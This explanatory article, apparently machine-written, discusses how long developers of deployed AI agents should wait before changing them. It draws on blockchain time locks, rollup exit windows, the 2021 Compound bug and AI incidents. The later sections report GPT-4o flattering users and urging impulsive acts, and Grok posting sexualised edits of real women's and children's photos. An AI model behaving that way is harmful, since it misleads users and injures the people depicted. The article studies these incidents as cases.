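# How long should a developer have to wait before changing a deployed AI agent?

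## What is an override delay, and why does its length matter?

An override delay is a fixed time that the developer of a deployed AI agent must wait between announcing a change to the agent and making it. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts on somebody's behalf, for example by sending documents, making payments, booking services or dealing with other agents. Developers normally change agents whenever they like, with immediate effect. Under an override delay, the developer must publish the change and leave the old version running for a period it chose in advance, such as a day or a week. The mechanism that enforces the wait, usually software, is called a time lock.

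The arrangement involves three parties. The developer builds the agent and can change it. On some platforms, a separate owner has the power to change the agent instead, and is treated here as the developer. The agent does the work. The counterparty is the person, firm or other agent that deals with the agent and relies on its behaviour.

### The commitment problem

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the example of a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agency built the agent and runs it for its own business. The family cannot inspect the agent, and the agency may have reason to steer the booking towards a hotel that pays it a commission. The two sides can write down terms, but that does not make the agent comply with them.

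Suppose the agent is trustworthy, and the family has good evidence of this, such as an audit or a long record of satisfied customers. All of that evidence concerns the version of the agent in use when it was gathered. If the agency can install a different version tonight, the agent's promise this afternoon is weak evidence of what it will do tomorrow. The agency may still be legally liable for a broken promise, but as Ciliberto and colleagues observe, compensation cannot undo every harm. For example, the family cannot take back a passport scan that the agent sent to the wrong address.

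*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, calls a commitment credible when other actors believe its maker will keep it. Credible commitments help people cooperate where trust is hard to establish, as in treaties and contracts, so developers have a reason to build agents that can make them. But the report also warns that a firm commitment can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and can be used for extortion and brinkmanship.

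One response is to restrict the agent's actions and leave its developer free to change it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties write their contract in a formal language (for example, total spending stays within 2,000 euros and the passport goes only to the consulate). Before the agent can pay, book or send anything, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with every clause, and a checking program runs the action only if the proof is valid. The guarantee holds for any agent, even a malicious one, so it should still hold if the model behind the agent changes. But it covers only what the parties can state precisely or leave to a judge they appointed at signing. Someone who hires an agent to audit code, for example, relies on it to read carefully, which is hard to write as a clause.

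An override delay binds the developer rather than the agent. It leaves the agent's conduct unspecified and guarantees only that the version a counterparty has checked will not disappear without warning. That warning comes before the agent changes, whereas the cancellation windows in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal across organisations, give a party some time to contest or unwind a high-value deal after an agent has made it. It is still unsettled what a new version of an agent owes to the people who dealt with the old one. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, lists versioning and legal continuity as open gaps.

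### How a time lock works

Software time locks are most common on blockchains, which are public ledgers that thousands of independent computers keep in sync. There, the locks are smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger. A change goes through four steps.

1. The developer queues the change. The time lock stores it together with the earliest moment at which it can take effect.
2. The time lock announces the change by writing a public record that anybody's monitoring software can pick up.
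3. Everybody waits. The old version stays in force, and counterparties can study the new one, object to it or leave.
4. When the wait is over, the developer (or in some designs anyone at all) applies the change. Until then the developer can cancel it.

The usefulness of a delay can depend on small details, such as whether queued changes expire. In the example that comes with OpenZeppelin's *Timelock*, a library of ready-made code for such contracts, the minimum delay is 24 hours, and a change then expires if nobody applies it within a further seven days. Without an expiry date, a developer could queue many changes, wait out the delays, and surprise its counterparties by applying one months later.

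The delay setting needs protection too, because a developer who could cut the delay to zero at will would effectively have no delay. OpenZeppelin therefore makes any change to the minimum delay wait in the same queue. A developer who wants to shorten a seven-day delay to one day must announce this seven days ahead, so the first change under the shorter delay can take effect no sooner than the eighth day. Changes already in the queue keep their original dates.

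### ERC-8172, a time lock for registered agents

The clearest example for AI agents is ERC-8172, a 2026 draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain. It extends *ERC-8004*, which specifies public registries where agents can list themselves and clients can rate them. Each agent's entry holds a pointer, such as a web address, to a registration file with the agent's name, description and the endpoints where other programs can reach it. The registries went live on 29 January 2026. Over 20,000 agents registered within weeks, according to *The Shape-Shifting Agent* (Antoine, 2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells blockchain monitoring tools.

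An agent's owner can change its pointer at any time, and the agent keeps its ratings. Antoine notes that a dishonest owner could earn good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, or win a recurring contract for code audits and then swap in instructions that produce quicker, sloppier reports. Worse, the owner could redirect a trusted agent to a hostile server that collects its clients' confidential data. Under the ERC-8004 specification, the registry emits a public event whenever someone sets an agent's on-chain metadata, so Antoine overstates the problem in saying that clients get no standard signal when metadata changes. But the event comes with the change, too late for clients to leave beforehand.

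Cyberpaisa, in *ERC-8172*, proposed a "cooldown period" before a new pointer takes effect, to give monitoring systems and users time to react. In the draft code that Antoine prints, the owner calls a function named `setAgentURIWithCooldown`. The contract then stores a pending-change record with three fields: the new pointer, an activation block, and a flag that shows whether the owner has cancelled. Blocks are the batches in which Ethereum records transactions, and because they arrive at a steady rate they can serve as a clock. The rule is simply

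activation block = current block + cooldown (in blocks)

and a cooldown of 300 blocks comes to roughly an hour. The contract also emits an event, `PendingURIChange`, which carries the old pointer, the new one and the activation block. The owner can withdraw the change with `cancelPendingChange`, which has an event of its own (`PendingURICancelled`). After the activation block anyone can call `applyPendingChange` and put the new pointer in force. Unlike OpenZeppelin's queue, the record has no expiry date.

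A client with a job under way could set an alert for the first event, and a platform could stop sending work to the agent until somebody has verified the new configuration. Both depend on someone watching, which Antoine thinks most clients don't do.

The draft has larger gaps than that. It sets no minimum cooldown, so an owner can choose zero. A contract can also permit immediate updates, as long as it emits an event named `URIChangedWithoutCooldown` each time. Counterparties would therefore have to look up each contract's cooldown. The draft also covers only the pointer, which Ethereum's specification allows to be an ordinary web address. Whoever runs a website can replace the file at an address without changing the address, and the model behind an endpoint can be replaced in the same way. An owner might therefore swap a good model for a cheap one without ever triggering the time lock.

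When Antoine wrote on 14 March 2026, ERC-8172 was an open pull request (a proposed addition to Ethereum's standards) that still needed a final reviewer. Even if the editors accept it, using it will be optional.

A time lock on the agent's code would do more than a time lock on a pointer, and some cloud services offer something close to it. They use trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what is inside. These environments can also issue a signed fingerprint of the code they are running. In Phala's *On-chain Governance Model*, a program receives the cryptographic keys it needs only if its fingerprint is on an approved list, and the customer can add an optional time lock on changes to that list. With the time lock in place, most upgrades have to wait because they change the fingerprint, as Phala explains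 elsewhere in its documentation. Lit Protocol also releases keys to approved code, but it has no time lock, and a change takes effect as soon as enough signers execute it.

### The TEE_HEE experiment

In 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport/Flashbots used the same kind of hardware to lock themselves out of the X (formerly Twitter) account of their AI agent, TEE_HEE. They wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* dates the first post to 30 October.

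The makers gave a program inside the sealed hardware the password to an email account that had no recovery options. The program replaced that password with one it generated itself. It then changed the password on the X account in the same way, linked that account to the sealed email address, and removed every phone number, connected app and open session. After that, the makers could not post as the agent. Outsiders could check this claim by comparing the published source code with the hardware's signed fingerprint.

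The lock lasted seven days from launch. After that the program would print the credentials to a log, so that the makers could recover the account or pass it to a new AI. Nous Research describes this release under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability", which explains its purpose, but gives no reason for choosing seven days. The makers acknowledged that the lock was limited because they could still shut down the one machine that ran the agent, and because they had to trust an outside service, OpenRouter, to run the language model faithfully.

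TEE_HEE's seven days started at launch, whereas an override delay starts again at each announcement. Someone who began to rely on the TEE_HEE account on the sixth day had about a day of protection left, and someone who arrived on the eighth day had none. With an override delay, a counterparty who arrives in the agent's third year gets as much warning as the first one did.

### Between a permanent lock and a promise of notice

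A developer could go further and permanently give up the power to change the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) uses the word "sovereign" for agents that generate and seal their own keys in secure hardware, so that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. Counterparties of such an agent don't have to worry that someone will rewrite it, but nobody can repair it either. When a smart contract called The DAO went wrong in 2016, stopping it took a contested change to the entire Ethereum network.

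At the other extreme, a developer can promise only to tell people first. Layerup, which runs AI agents in the cloud for its customers, promises to notify them before non-critical updates. That is useful to a customer who trusts the vendor. But a promise alone doesn't stop the vendor from installing the update first and apologising afterwards, in which case the customer can again only complain or sue.

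An override delay lets the developer change anything about a deployed agent, but only after giving notice and waiting for a set period. Its usefulness depends on its length. A delay of a few seconds is hardly better than a promise of notice, and a delay of fifty years effectively prevents the developer from changing the agent at all.

### The two costs

A delay that is too short harms counterparties, who have to notice the announcement, work out what it means for them and wind up their dealings. Their exit window is the delay minus the time that leaving takes. It may be too short to be useful, and there is no window at all if leaving takes longer than the delay.

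If the delay is too long, faults do more harm. A known flaw is a fault that the developer has found but not yet repaired, and waiting harm is the harm it causes because its repair must wait out the delay. Phala's documentation gives an example. When a customer discovers that an approved program is compromised, removing it from the approved list has to go through the time lock like any other change, and nobody can skip the wait. With a 72-hour delay, the compromised program can keep receiving keys for three days. Phala defends this as intentional, since it keeps every change open to review, and advises customers to plan their incident response around it. Users of Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, faced the same problem in 2021, when a known bug kept paying out tokens while its fix waited.

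The mechanism can't distinguish a repair from a betrayal, because both are changes to the agent. A developer can try to separate them with a tiered delay, in which different kinds of change wait for different lengths of time. It can also set up an emergency route, which lets a change that would normally wait take effect at once, perhaps with the joint approval of a group of named people (a security council). Either device reduces waiting harm by letting the developer change the agent faster, but a counterparty then has to consider what other changes the developer could make the same way.

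### What anyone has said about the length

Few people have directly addressed how long the delay should be for AI agents. Cyberpaisa left the length of the cooldown open for discussion. Phala recommends 24 to 72 hours for systems in production and one to four hours for others, without deriving either range. Chainscore Labs suggests seven days for a critical update to a model that affects financial transactions and 24 hours for a minor tweak, because it holds that the delay should match the change's potential impact. Its guide is a vendor's, and is weak evidence for anything beyond what the vendor advises. The principle is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many days a given impact warrants. The seven-day figure is also well above Phala's maximum of 72 hours for production systems.

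Most of the evidence therefore has to come by analogy from fields with longer experience of fixed waits. Security researchers work with disclosure deadlines, after which they publish a flaw whether or not the vendor has fixed it. Regulators use notice-and-comment, in which they publish a proposed rule, take comments and then issue the final rule. Financial services on blockchains have used time locks with real money at stake. The lengths of these waits may not carry over to AI agents, particularly from the first two fields, where those who must react are mostly people working in organisations. An agent's counterparty may be a program that can read an announcement and leave within seconds, or a family in the middle of a three-night trip.

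## How long do counterparties need?

The shortest delay that lets a counterparty finish its open business or get out before a change takes effect is a sum:

minimum useful delay = time to notice + time to judge + time to leave

Suppose a firm uses an outside agent to check its invoices (the durations here are invented). Somebody at the firm reads the developer's announcements on working days, so a notice published on a Friday evening can go unread for nearly three days. Testing the new version on old invoices takes two days and moving to another supplier takes four, so the firm needs about nine days in total. If the developer waits only seven days, the firm has an exit window of 7 − 4 = 3 days. It needs about five days to notice and test the change, so it would be stuck with the new version for about two days.

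The firm could cut the total to seven days by starting to move before it has finished testing, but it would then pay for some moves it didn't need. A delay that is slightly too short can therefore drive careful counterparties away even when the change is harmless.

### The exit window on rollups

People already do this subtraction for rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions themselves and settle on another blockchain, usually Ethereum. A contract on Ethereum holds users' deposits, and whoever can upgrade that contract could take them. L2BEAT, an organisation that rates the risks of rollups, makes the exit window one of its ratings in *The Risk Rosette Framework*.

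In one case on L2BEAT's site, an upgrade waits eight days on the rollup and then three days on Ethereum. If the rollup's operator ignores a user's transaction, the user can force it through, but this takes up to a day. That leaves an exit window of 8 + 3 − 1 = 10 days.

Because the time needed to leave is fixed, lengthening a short delay increases the exit window by a larger proportion than the delay itself. A proposal on the voting site Tally would lengthen one of the rollup Arbitrum's delays from three days to eight, partly to give users more time to withdraw. With the other figures from L2BEAT's example, this change would raise the total delay from 6 days to 11 and double the exit window from 5 days to 10.

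Estimates of how long counterparties need to leave should assume that the developer won't help them. L2BEAT's *Stages edge cases* notes that the standard version of one common rollup system lets a guardian pause withdrawals for three months, or for six with two pauses in a row. The pauses let the guardian respond to threats, but a long one could outlast any ordinary exit window. The developer of an AI agent could similarly delay a departing customer by being slow to hand over the customer's records. A notice period protects customers only if they can leave before it ends, so the exit procedure should work without the developer's help.

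Many systems offer no exit window. IPTF, an Ethereum project that documents designs for institutions, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 rollups and similar systems allowed instant upgrades.

### How L2BEAT derived a dispute period

L2BEAT has also had to justify a different wait, the dispute period for optimistic rollups, and has been unusually explicit about how long people need to react. An optimistic rollup regularly posts a claim to Ethereum about who owns what, and Ethereum accepts it unless somebody proves it false within the dispute period. If a false claim is accepted, a thief can withdraw other people's deposits. The usual period was seven days, and L2BEAT made this the minimum for "Stage 1", its middle grade.

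According to L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, the two sides should need less than one day of the seven-day challenge period to argue their dispute, although many people believed they needed all seven. The other six days allow for an attack in which somebody controls most of Ethereum's validators (the computers that approve its blocks) and uses them to keep the proof off the ledger. L2BEAT allowed 24 hours to detect the attack and five days for the community to agree on, write and activate a version of Ethereum that penalises the attackers.

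The five-day figure is the least certain part. L2BEAT called its timeline a sketch and knew of no earlier precise discussion, so it was mostly justifying a number already in use. One commenter called the number somewhat arbitrary, because the change to Ethereum after The DAO's failure took nearly a month. But Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, pointed out that Ethereum's fastest emergency change, in 2016, took six days.

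In April 2026 L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* reduced the minimum for Stage 1 to five days. Users of these rollups already rely on a security council that can upgrade the system immediately, so L2BEAT and the developers it consulted thought that requiring protection against a majority attack was excessive. The remaining threats to protect against were bribery and network failures.

In a bribery attack, the attacker pays validators to leave the proof out. It must outbid the defender's tip in every block of the period, while the defender pays only once. Hence

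tip needed = attacker's budget ÷ number of blocks in the period

Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, or 7,200 a day. L2BEAT's *Cont*, an earlier discussion post, calculated that a defender facing an attacker with $10 billion needs about $33 million if the period is one hour, $1.39 million if it is a day and $200,000 if it is a week. Most of the saving comes from going from an hour to a day, which saves the defender over $31 million. Going from a day to a week saves only about $1.2 million more. L2BEAT settled on one day, which lets a defender with about $14 million beat an attacker with $100 billion.

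For network failures, L2BEAT took the worst case in Ethereum's history, about 12 hours, and multiplied it by eight to get four days. It gave no reason for choosing eight, beyond wanting room for more severe attacks. So four of the five days depend on L2BEAT's judgement of how much margin is enough.

### Buterin's case for one or two days

The 12-hour figure comes from Buterin's *I think it's ok to allow stage 1 rollups shorter withdrawal windows*. He wanted a shorter withdrawal period because the wait ties up the money of firms that advance withdrawals to users, and those firms pass on the cost. In his worst case, the fraud happens just after the only honest watcher goes to bed, and the network splits as the watcher wakes up. The watcher loses 8 hours to sleep and 12 to the split, which leaves a few hours to submit the proof within a day.

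Buterin conceded that one day is too short for anything that needs deliberation. In that time, a newcomer could not set up the software and check it well enough to risk the deposit of 3,600 ether, and six members of an eight-person security council could not agree on a response to a bug. He proposed letting any one member extend the period to seven days or more. The normal wait then only has to be long enough for the quickest member to notice a problem and extend it.

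These are dispute periods, and their lengths don't apply to upgrade delays. One honest watcher can defeat a false claim for everyone, but each counterparty has to make its own exit before an upgrade. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* therefore sets separate exit windows for upgrades, of 7 or 30 days depending on the grade.

A developer can still use this method by listing what might delay its counterparties, finding the worst recorded case of each, and adding together any that could happen in succession. One commenter warned L2BEAT against analysing attacks separately, because a determined attacker would combine them. The developer should then disclose how much margin it has added.

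A waiting period counted in blocks can also turn out shorter than intended. According to L2BEAT, Arbitrum's main rollup had a dispute period of 6 days and 8 hours instead of seven days, because its configuration assumed a block every 13 seconds and Ethereum now produces one every 12. ERC-8172 also counts its cooldown in blocks, so the same mistake is possible.

### Software agents, people and firms

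A software agent that watches continuously can notice an announcement within seconds, though judging the change may take longer. The agent can read new instructions at once, but it has to run tests to find out whether a new model audits code as carefully as the old one, and its owner may want to approve the decision. To leave, it may only need to send its next job elsewhere. A day could be plenty for such a counterparty. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal objected to the allowance for sleep on similar grounds, arguing that software should file these proofs automatically.

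A firm may need more time than an ordinary user, because it may have to find another supplier, renegotiate a contract and retrain staff. But it may depend less on the delay, because it has other protections. IPTF observes that institutions dealing with each other may accept the risk of sudden upgrades, because they can share control of the upgrade key and can sue. It treats a guaranteed exit as essential for ordinary users.

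Regular users of AI assistants are a harder case. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that developers owe these users fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes to a beneficiary. One is candour, which Lange says requires advance notice of material changes, reasons that users can follow, and a meaningful way out with "reasonable transition periods between announcement and implementation". Lange doesn't say how long is reasonable, but explains that users need more time than it takes to read a notice because they build routines around one version of an assistant, and some become attached to it. Lange cites a study of a companion app's user forum, where the share of posts about mental health rose roughly fivefold after an undisclosed update to the app.

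Lange also asks developers to let users take their conversation history and personalisation with them where the infrastructure allows, which would shorten the time to leave. Developers can shorten the other two terms by notifying each counterparty directly instead of posting on a website, and by publishing test results that compare the old version with the new one. A developer that finds a long delay too burdensome should try these measures first.

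### Treaties

States have more to rearrange than firms do, and treaties give them more time. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement on climate change requires at least one year's notice, which a state can't give during its first three years in the agreement. A developer that changes its agent is like the withdrawing state, because it abandons conduct that others have relied on.

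Neither treaty gives a reason for its notice period. High stakes alone don't seem to lead to long notice, since the treaty on nuclear weapons has the shorter period. A plausible reason is that this treaty allows withdrawal only when a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and a state that believes this is unlikely to wait a year. If so, the drafters weighed the other parties' need for time against the withdrawing state's urgency.

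The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows how a notice period can fail. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June with one day left. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. A time lock can prevent this by restarting the full delay whenever a developer cancels a change and announces it again.

### Letting existing agreements finish under the old terms

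The time to leave is often the longest part of the total, and a developer can remove much of it by applying a change only to new business. If the family partway through a three-night trip keeps the version of the travel agent it booked with, it doesn't need to leave. The invoice-checking firm would need only the five days it takes to notice and judge the change, and even less if the developer told it the current version at each signing.

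Lange defends something close to this on moral grounds, arguing that developers may design an assistant as they like at first but have "no authority to impose new designs on users who enrolled in earlier ones". Lange makes exceptions for changes that comply with the law, prevent abuse, or protect minors and third parties, if that is the developer's real reason. Many repairs of known flaws would fall under these exceptions, so the principle would mostly restrict redesigns.

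In *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain ZK Rollups*, Chaliasos, Firsov and Livshits (2024) modelled the rules of rollups in Alloy, a language whose software searches small cases for sequences of events that break a stated guarantee. They argue that a time lock alone can't guarantee an exit. A user who asks to withdraw in good time might still be in the queue when the delay ends, because other requests came first or an attacker flooded the queue.

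Their alternative has four steps.

1. The administrator announces the upgrade.
2. For a set period, the rollup accepts requests from users who want to leave.
3. It then closes the queue and processes every request in it under the old rules.
4. The upgrade takes effect once the queue is empty.

Under this scheme, users have to notice the upgrade, judge it and file a withdrawal request before the queue closes. The delay doesn't have to cover the time it takes to process withdrawals. However, the wait no longer has a fixed length, and a large number of requests would postpone the upgrade instead of leaving users unable to withdraw before it takes effect.

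Lehman's *Beyond Stage 2* goes further and describes rollups that nobody can upgrade. To change anything, the developers deploy a new rollup alongside the old one, and users can choose to move. Lehman co-founded a company with a competing design, and so has an interest in criticizing exit windows.

Keeping the old terms has drawbacks for an AI agent. The developer has to run two versions at once, which may be impossible if an outside supplier retires the underlying model. Any known flaw in the old version stays in use until the last old agreement ends, or indefinitely if an agreement has no end date. Counterparties who prefer the old version might also hurry to sign long contracts once they hear of the change. The developer can limit these problems by protecting only agreements made before the announcement, and only up to a maximum term.

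The promise also has to bind the developer. Hauser (2026), in *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement*, proves that a restriction on a digital asset isn't irrevocable if the holder of the controlling key can always authorise something that weakens the restriction. A developer that can switch off the old version whenever it likes is in much the same position.

### Counterparties who don't watch or can't leave

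The sum only holds if somebody reads the announcement, because no delay is long enough for a counterparty who never checks. Seven days is enough for one who checks once a week and can judge the change and leave immediately. Lehman lists the need to keep watching and be ready to withdraw at short notice among the burdens that exit windows place on users. A monitoring service can do most of the watching for thousands of clients, but the clients still have to respond, so the time to notice should be counted until the alert reaches somebody with the authority to act.

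Some counterparties notice in time and still can't leave. Lehman gives the example of a contract that releases tokens to their owner once a week. Under a 30-day exit window, the owner may have only about 23 usable days, and with quarterly releases there may be none. IPTF adds that many users have lent out or pooled their assets through other programs, most of which have no procedure for a forced exit. For AI agents, the equivalent might be an employee whose employer chose the agent. Lange leaves such non-voluntary users as an open question.

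A longer delay helps the owner of the weekly contract. The employee can use the time only to prepare or object, so they need some other protection, such as a say in the change or a right to keep the old terms.

### The rush to exit

An announcement can also set off a rush that makes everyone's exit slower and more expensive. Using assumptions from Buterin, Lehman estimates that emptying a large rollup would cost $900 million if 3 million users each withdrew 10 assets at $30 per withdrawal. Since announcing a hostile upgrade would cost almost nothing, an attacker could threaten one and demand a payment slightly smaller than the cost of leaving.

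Under the same assumptions, the exit would take about 14 days even if Ethereum processed nothing else. Each withdrawal uses 120,000 units of Ethereum's capacity and a block holds 36 million, so at most 300 fit in a block, and thirty million withdrawals would fill 100,000 blocks. A user who could leave within minutes on an ordinary day might then need more than a week. When users share a limited capacity for exits, the time allowed for leaving should be long enough for all of them to leave.

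An AI agent's customers face no such queue if they can send their next job elsewhere. A queue could form if thousands of firms needed the same few replacement suppliers, or if the developer had to export every customer's records by hand.

Lido, a service that pools its users' ether and stakes it (locks it up to help run Ethereum), concluded that a fixed delay would not work. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that all exits by Ethereum's validators go through a single queue of limited capacity, so a large withdrawal can take weeks or months. Since mid-2025, the delay has depended on how many Lido tokens objecting users deposit in a locked contract. Once the deposits reach 1% of the supply, they delay changes by 5 to 45 days, depending on the amount deposited. At 10%, they block all changes until everybody in the contract has withdrawn.

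In the forum thread on Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, one member worried that Lido could lose more than half of its stakers in 45 days and collapse. The reply was that opposition on this scale would mean something had already gone terribly wrong, and many of those stakers would leave anyway. The same member asked whether a small group could use the scheme to delay a useful change. It could, but only after locking up 1% of everything staked through Lido.

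## How much harm can a known flaw do while its fix waits?

The time that counterparties need comes at the price of waiting harm, which can be written as a difference:

waiting harm = harm with the delay − harm if the developer had installed the repair as soon as it was ready

A waiting period adds only the harm the flaw does after the fix is ready. Harm done before anyone finds the flaw, or while engineers are writing the fix, would happen without a waiting period.

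### How waiting harm accumulates

Some flaws do about the same damage each day, as when a booking agent adds a wrong fee to every order. Others do more damage as more people learn to exploit them, for example if a certain phrase makes an agent reveal confidential files. The total harm is capped if there is only so much to lose, such as the money in an account that the agent controls.

Some harm, such as the leak of a passport scan, can't be undone. For a single event of this kind, a more useful measure is the chance that it happens before the fix. If the chance is p each day, the chance over a delay of D days is 1 − (1 − p)^D.

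The figures below are invented. The three money losses all start at €10,000 a day.

| Type of harm | 2 days | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | €20,000 | €70,000 | €300,000 | €900,000 |
| Growing (daily rate doubles every week) | €22,000 | €101,000 | €1.9 million | €749 million |
| Capped at €50,000 | €20,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Irreversible event, 2% chance a day | 4% | 13% | 45% | 84% |

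The harm from a real flaw would not keep doubling for 90 days, because the victims or money would run out first. Over a long delay, the estimated harm depends almost entirely on when the growth stops, which is hard to know in advance. With the capped flaw, all the losses occur by the fifth day, so cutting a 90-day delay to seven days would prevent none of them. The developer has to choose the delay before it knows what kind of flaw it will face.

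### The Compound bug of 2021

The best-documented case of harm done while a fix waited comes from Compound, a lending service on Ethereum. Compound rewards lenders and borrowers with a token called COMP, and holders of COMP vote on changes to the software. According to Compound's documentation, a proposal goes through two days of review, three days of voting and two days in a time lock. A repair has to go through all three stages, so the effective delay is seven days.

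Compound's April 2021 proposal, *Governance Analysis Period*, introduced the review stage partly to give developers time to check new code for errors. The review didn't catch the error in Proposal 62, which was meant to let voters set separate reward rates for lenders and borrowers. Voters approved the proposal by 729,781 to 0, and it took effect on 29 September 2021.

Within hours, some users found that they could claim far more COMP than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported that evening that users had already taken about 168,000 tokens, leaving 112,000 in the contract that paid the rewards. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that the loss could not exceed the combined 280,000 tokens, then worth about $80 million. Users' deposits were safe, but nobody could stop the rewards. Compound's emergency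 "pause guardian" could suspend only certain functions, such as borrowing, not reward payments.

Within hours, a community member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched off all COMP rewards until somebody wrote a proper repair. But this would have caused transactions to fail on some other services, which claimed rewards automatically whenever their customers made a transaction. Index Coop's *COMP-63 & COMP-64* records a committee vote of three to one against the proposal for this reason. Proposal 63 passed anyway, but its proposer cancelled it on 6 October. By then voters were considering Proposal 64, which corrected the payments without breaking the other services.

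### The refill on 3 October

Leshner's limit of 280,000 turned out to be wrong. Most of the COMP set aside for users sat in a second contract, the Reservoir, which released half a token per Ethereum block. The released tokens moved only when somebody called the `drip()` function. Anybody could call it, but nobody had for about two months. Leshner later said, in a statement quoted in CoinGape's *COMP tanks 8% after facing second exploit in less than a week*, that developers had hoped a fix would take effect before anybody called `drip()`.

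Somebody called the function on 3 October, three and a half days after the first losses, which moved another 202,472.5 tokens into Compound's faulty contract. Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again* reported that four users soon took $21.5 million of the $68 million transferred. Another five addresses could have claimed the rest.

The main token counts fit together once claimed, returned and untouched tokens are separated:

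| COMP tokens | 29 September | 3 October | 14 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 280,000 | about 490,000 | about 493,000 |
| Claimed | 168,000 | 354,000 | about 363,000 |
| Returned | none reported | 117,000 | 163,000 |
| Claimed and not returned | 168,000 | 237,000 | about 200,000 |
| Still in the contract | 112,000 | 136,000 | 130,000 |

The last column comes from Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). The exposed and claimed totals are sums of its figures. Tally's newsletter gives a final loss of roughly 190,000 tokens instead of 200,000, mainly because it starts from about 480,000 exposed tokens, which is closer to the sum of the two known amounts, 280,000 and 202,472.5.

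The dollar figures vary much more, because the price of COMP moved during the week and some totals include tokens that nobody took. Rekt's *Compound* reaches $147 million by adding the original $80 million, $22 million claimed after the refill and $45 million still at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* gives a higher figure, which would match 490,000 tokens at about $330 each. The 190,000 tokens that Tally counts as lost were worth around $60 million.

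Users gave back about 45% of what they had claimed. Leshner had asked them to return the tokens and keep 10%, and threatened to report them to the US tax authority if they didn't. He later apologised for the threat.

Sources also disagree about when the bug was fixed. Compound Digest says Proposal 64 took effect on 8 October, while Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* says Saturday, which was the 9th. Time zones may explain the difference. Either way, the bug paid out for more than a week. Even after the fix, some users couldn't claim the rewards they were owed, and the proposal to restore these was still being voted on as of 14 October.

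### How much of Compound's loss came from the wait?

Users took the first 168,000 tokens within hours, so even the shortest realistic delay would have been too long to save them. An immediate stop that evening might have saved most of the other 112,000, worth about $32 million at the time. With that stop in place, the refill would have done no harm.

A two-day process would probably have been too slow to save the 112,000. The later figures imply that almost all of them were gone by the refill, though not exactly when they went. But it could have prevented the $21.5 million loss that followed. Proposal 63, a crude repair that would have broken other services, was ready within hours, so it could have taken effect by about 2 October, the day before the refill. Proposal 64 would still have been too late. It finished its five days of review and voting on 7 October, so its author must have submitted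 it around 2 October, and a two-day wait would have ended on the 4th.

The last five days of the wait did little further damage, but only because the people who could have taken the remaining 130,000 tokens didn't, which a developer can't count on.

Tally concluded in its newsletter that the long process significantly hampered the response. It suggested that shorter delays might make sense for young systems whose voting power is already concentrated. According to Blockworks, Leshner instead told Bloomberg that such projects should improve how they introduce changes.

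Compound had a similar problem in August 2022, when an upgrade to its price feed blocked the market for ether deposits. The fix only restored the previous price feed, which users already knew, but it still had to wait the same seven days. Boardroom quotes a review by OpenZeppelin, Compound's security adviser, which found that the process "added a great deal of friction". This kind of harm accumulates at a steadier rate, since each day of waiting is another day without service.

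### The GPT-4o rollback

The companies that run large AI models can usually change them at once, so their incidents show how quickly developers can fix a flaw when they don't have to wait. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model's behaviour was flawed. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The repair was therefore complete about two days after OpenAI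 was sure of the flaw.

Suppose OpenAI had been bound by an override delay and had announced the new instructions that Sunday night. A two-day delay would have ended on Tuesday night, by which time the real rollback was complete or nearly so. A seven-day delay would have ended on 4 May, a 30-day delay on 27 May and a 90-day delay on 26 July. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

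The faulty update would have had to wait too, but this might not have helped. OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company overruled them. Outsiders who could only read an announcement would have had even less evidence. If nobody catches the fault during the wait, the bad version only arrives later and then stays longer, because the fix has to wait too.

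### Grok's image editing

Harm grew much faster with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can ask Grok's account there to alter photographs. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress women and children in real pictures, and it posted the results publicly.

It is unclear when xAI learned of the flaw. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported on 2 January that the company had been silent for days about an image of two young girls that Grok had generated on 28 December. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, says it contacted the company that runs X on 5 January, so that company knew by then.

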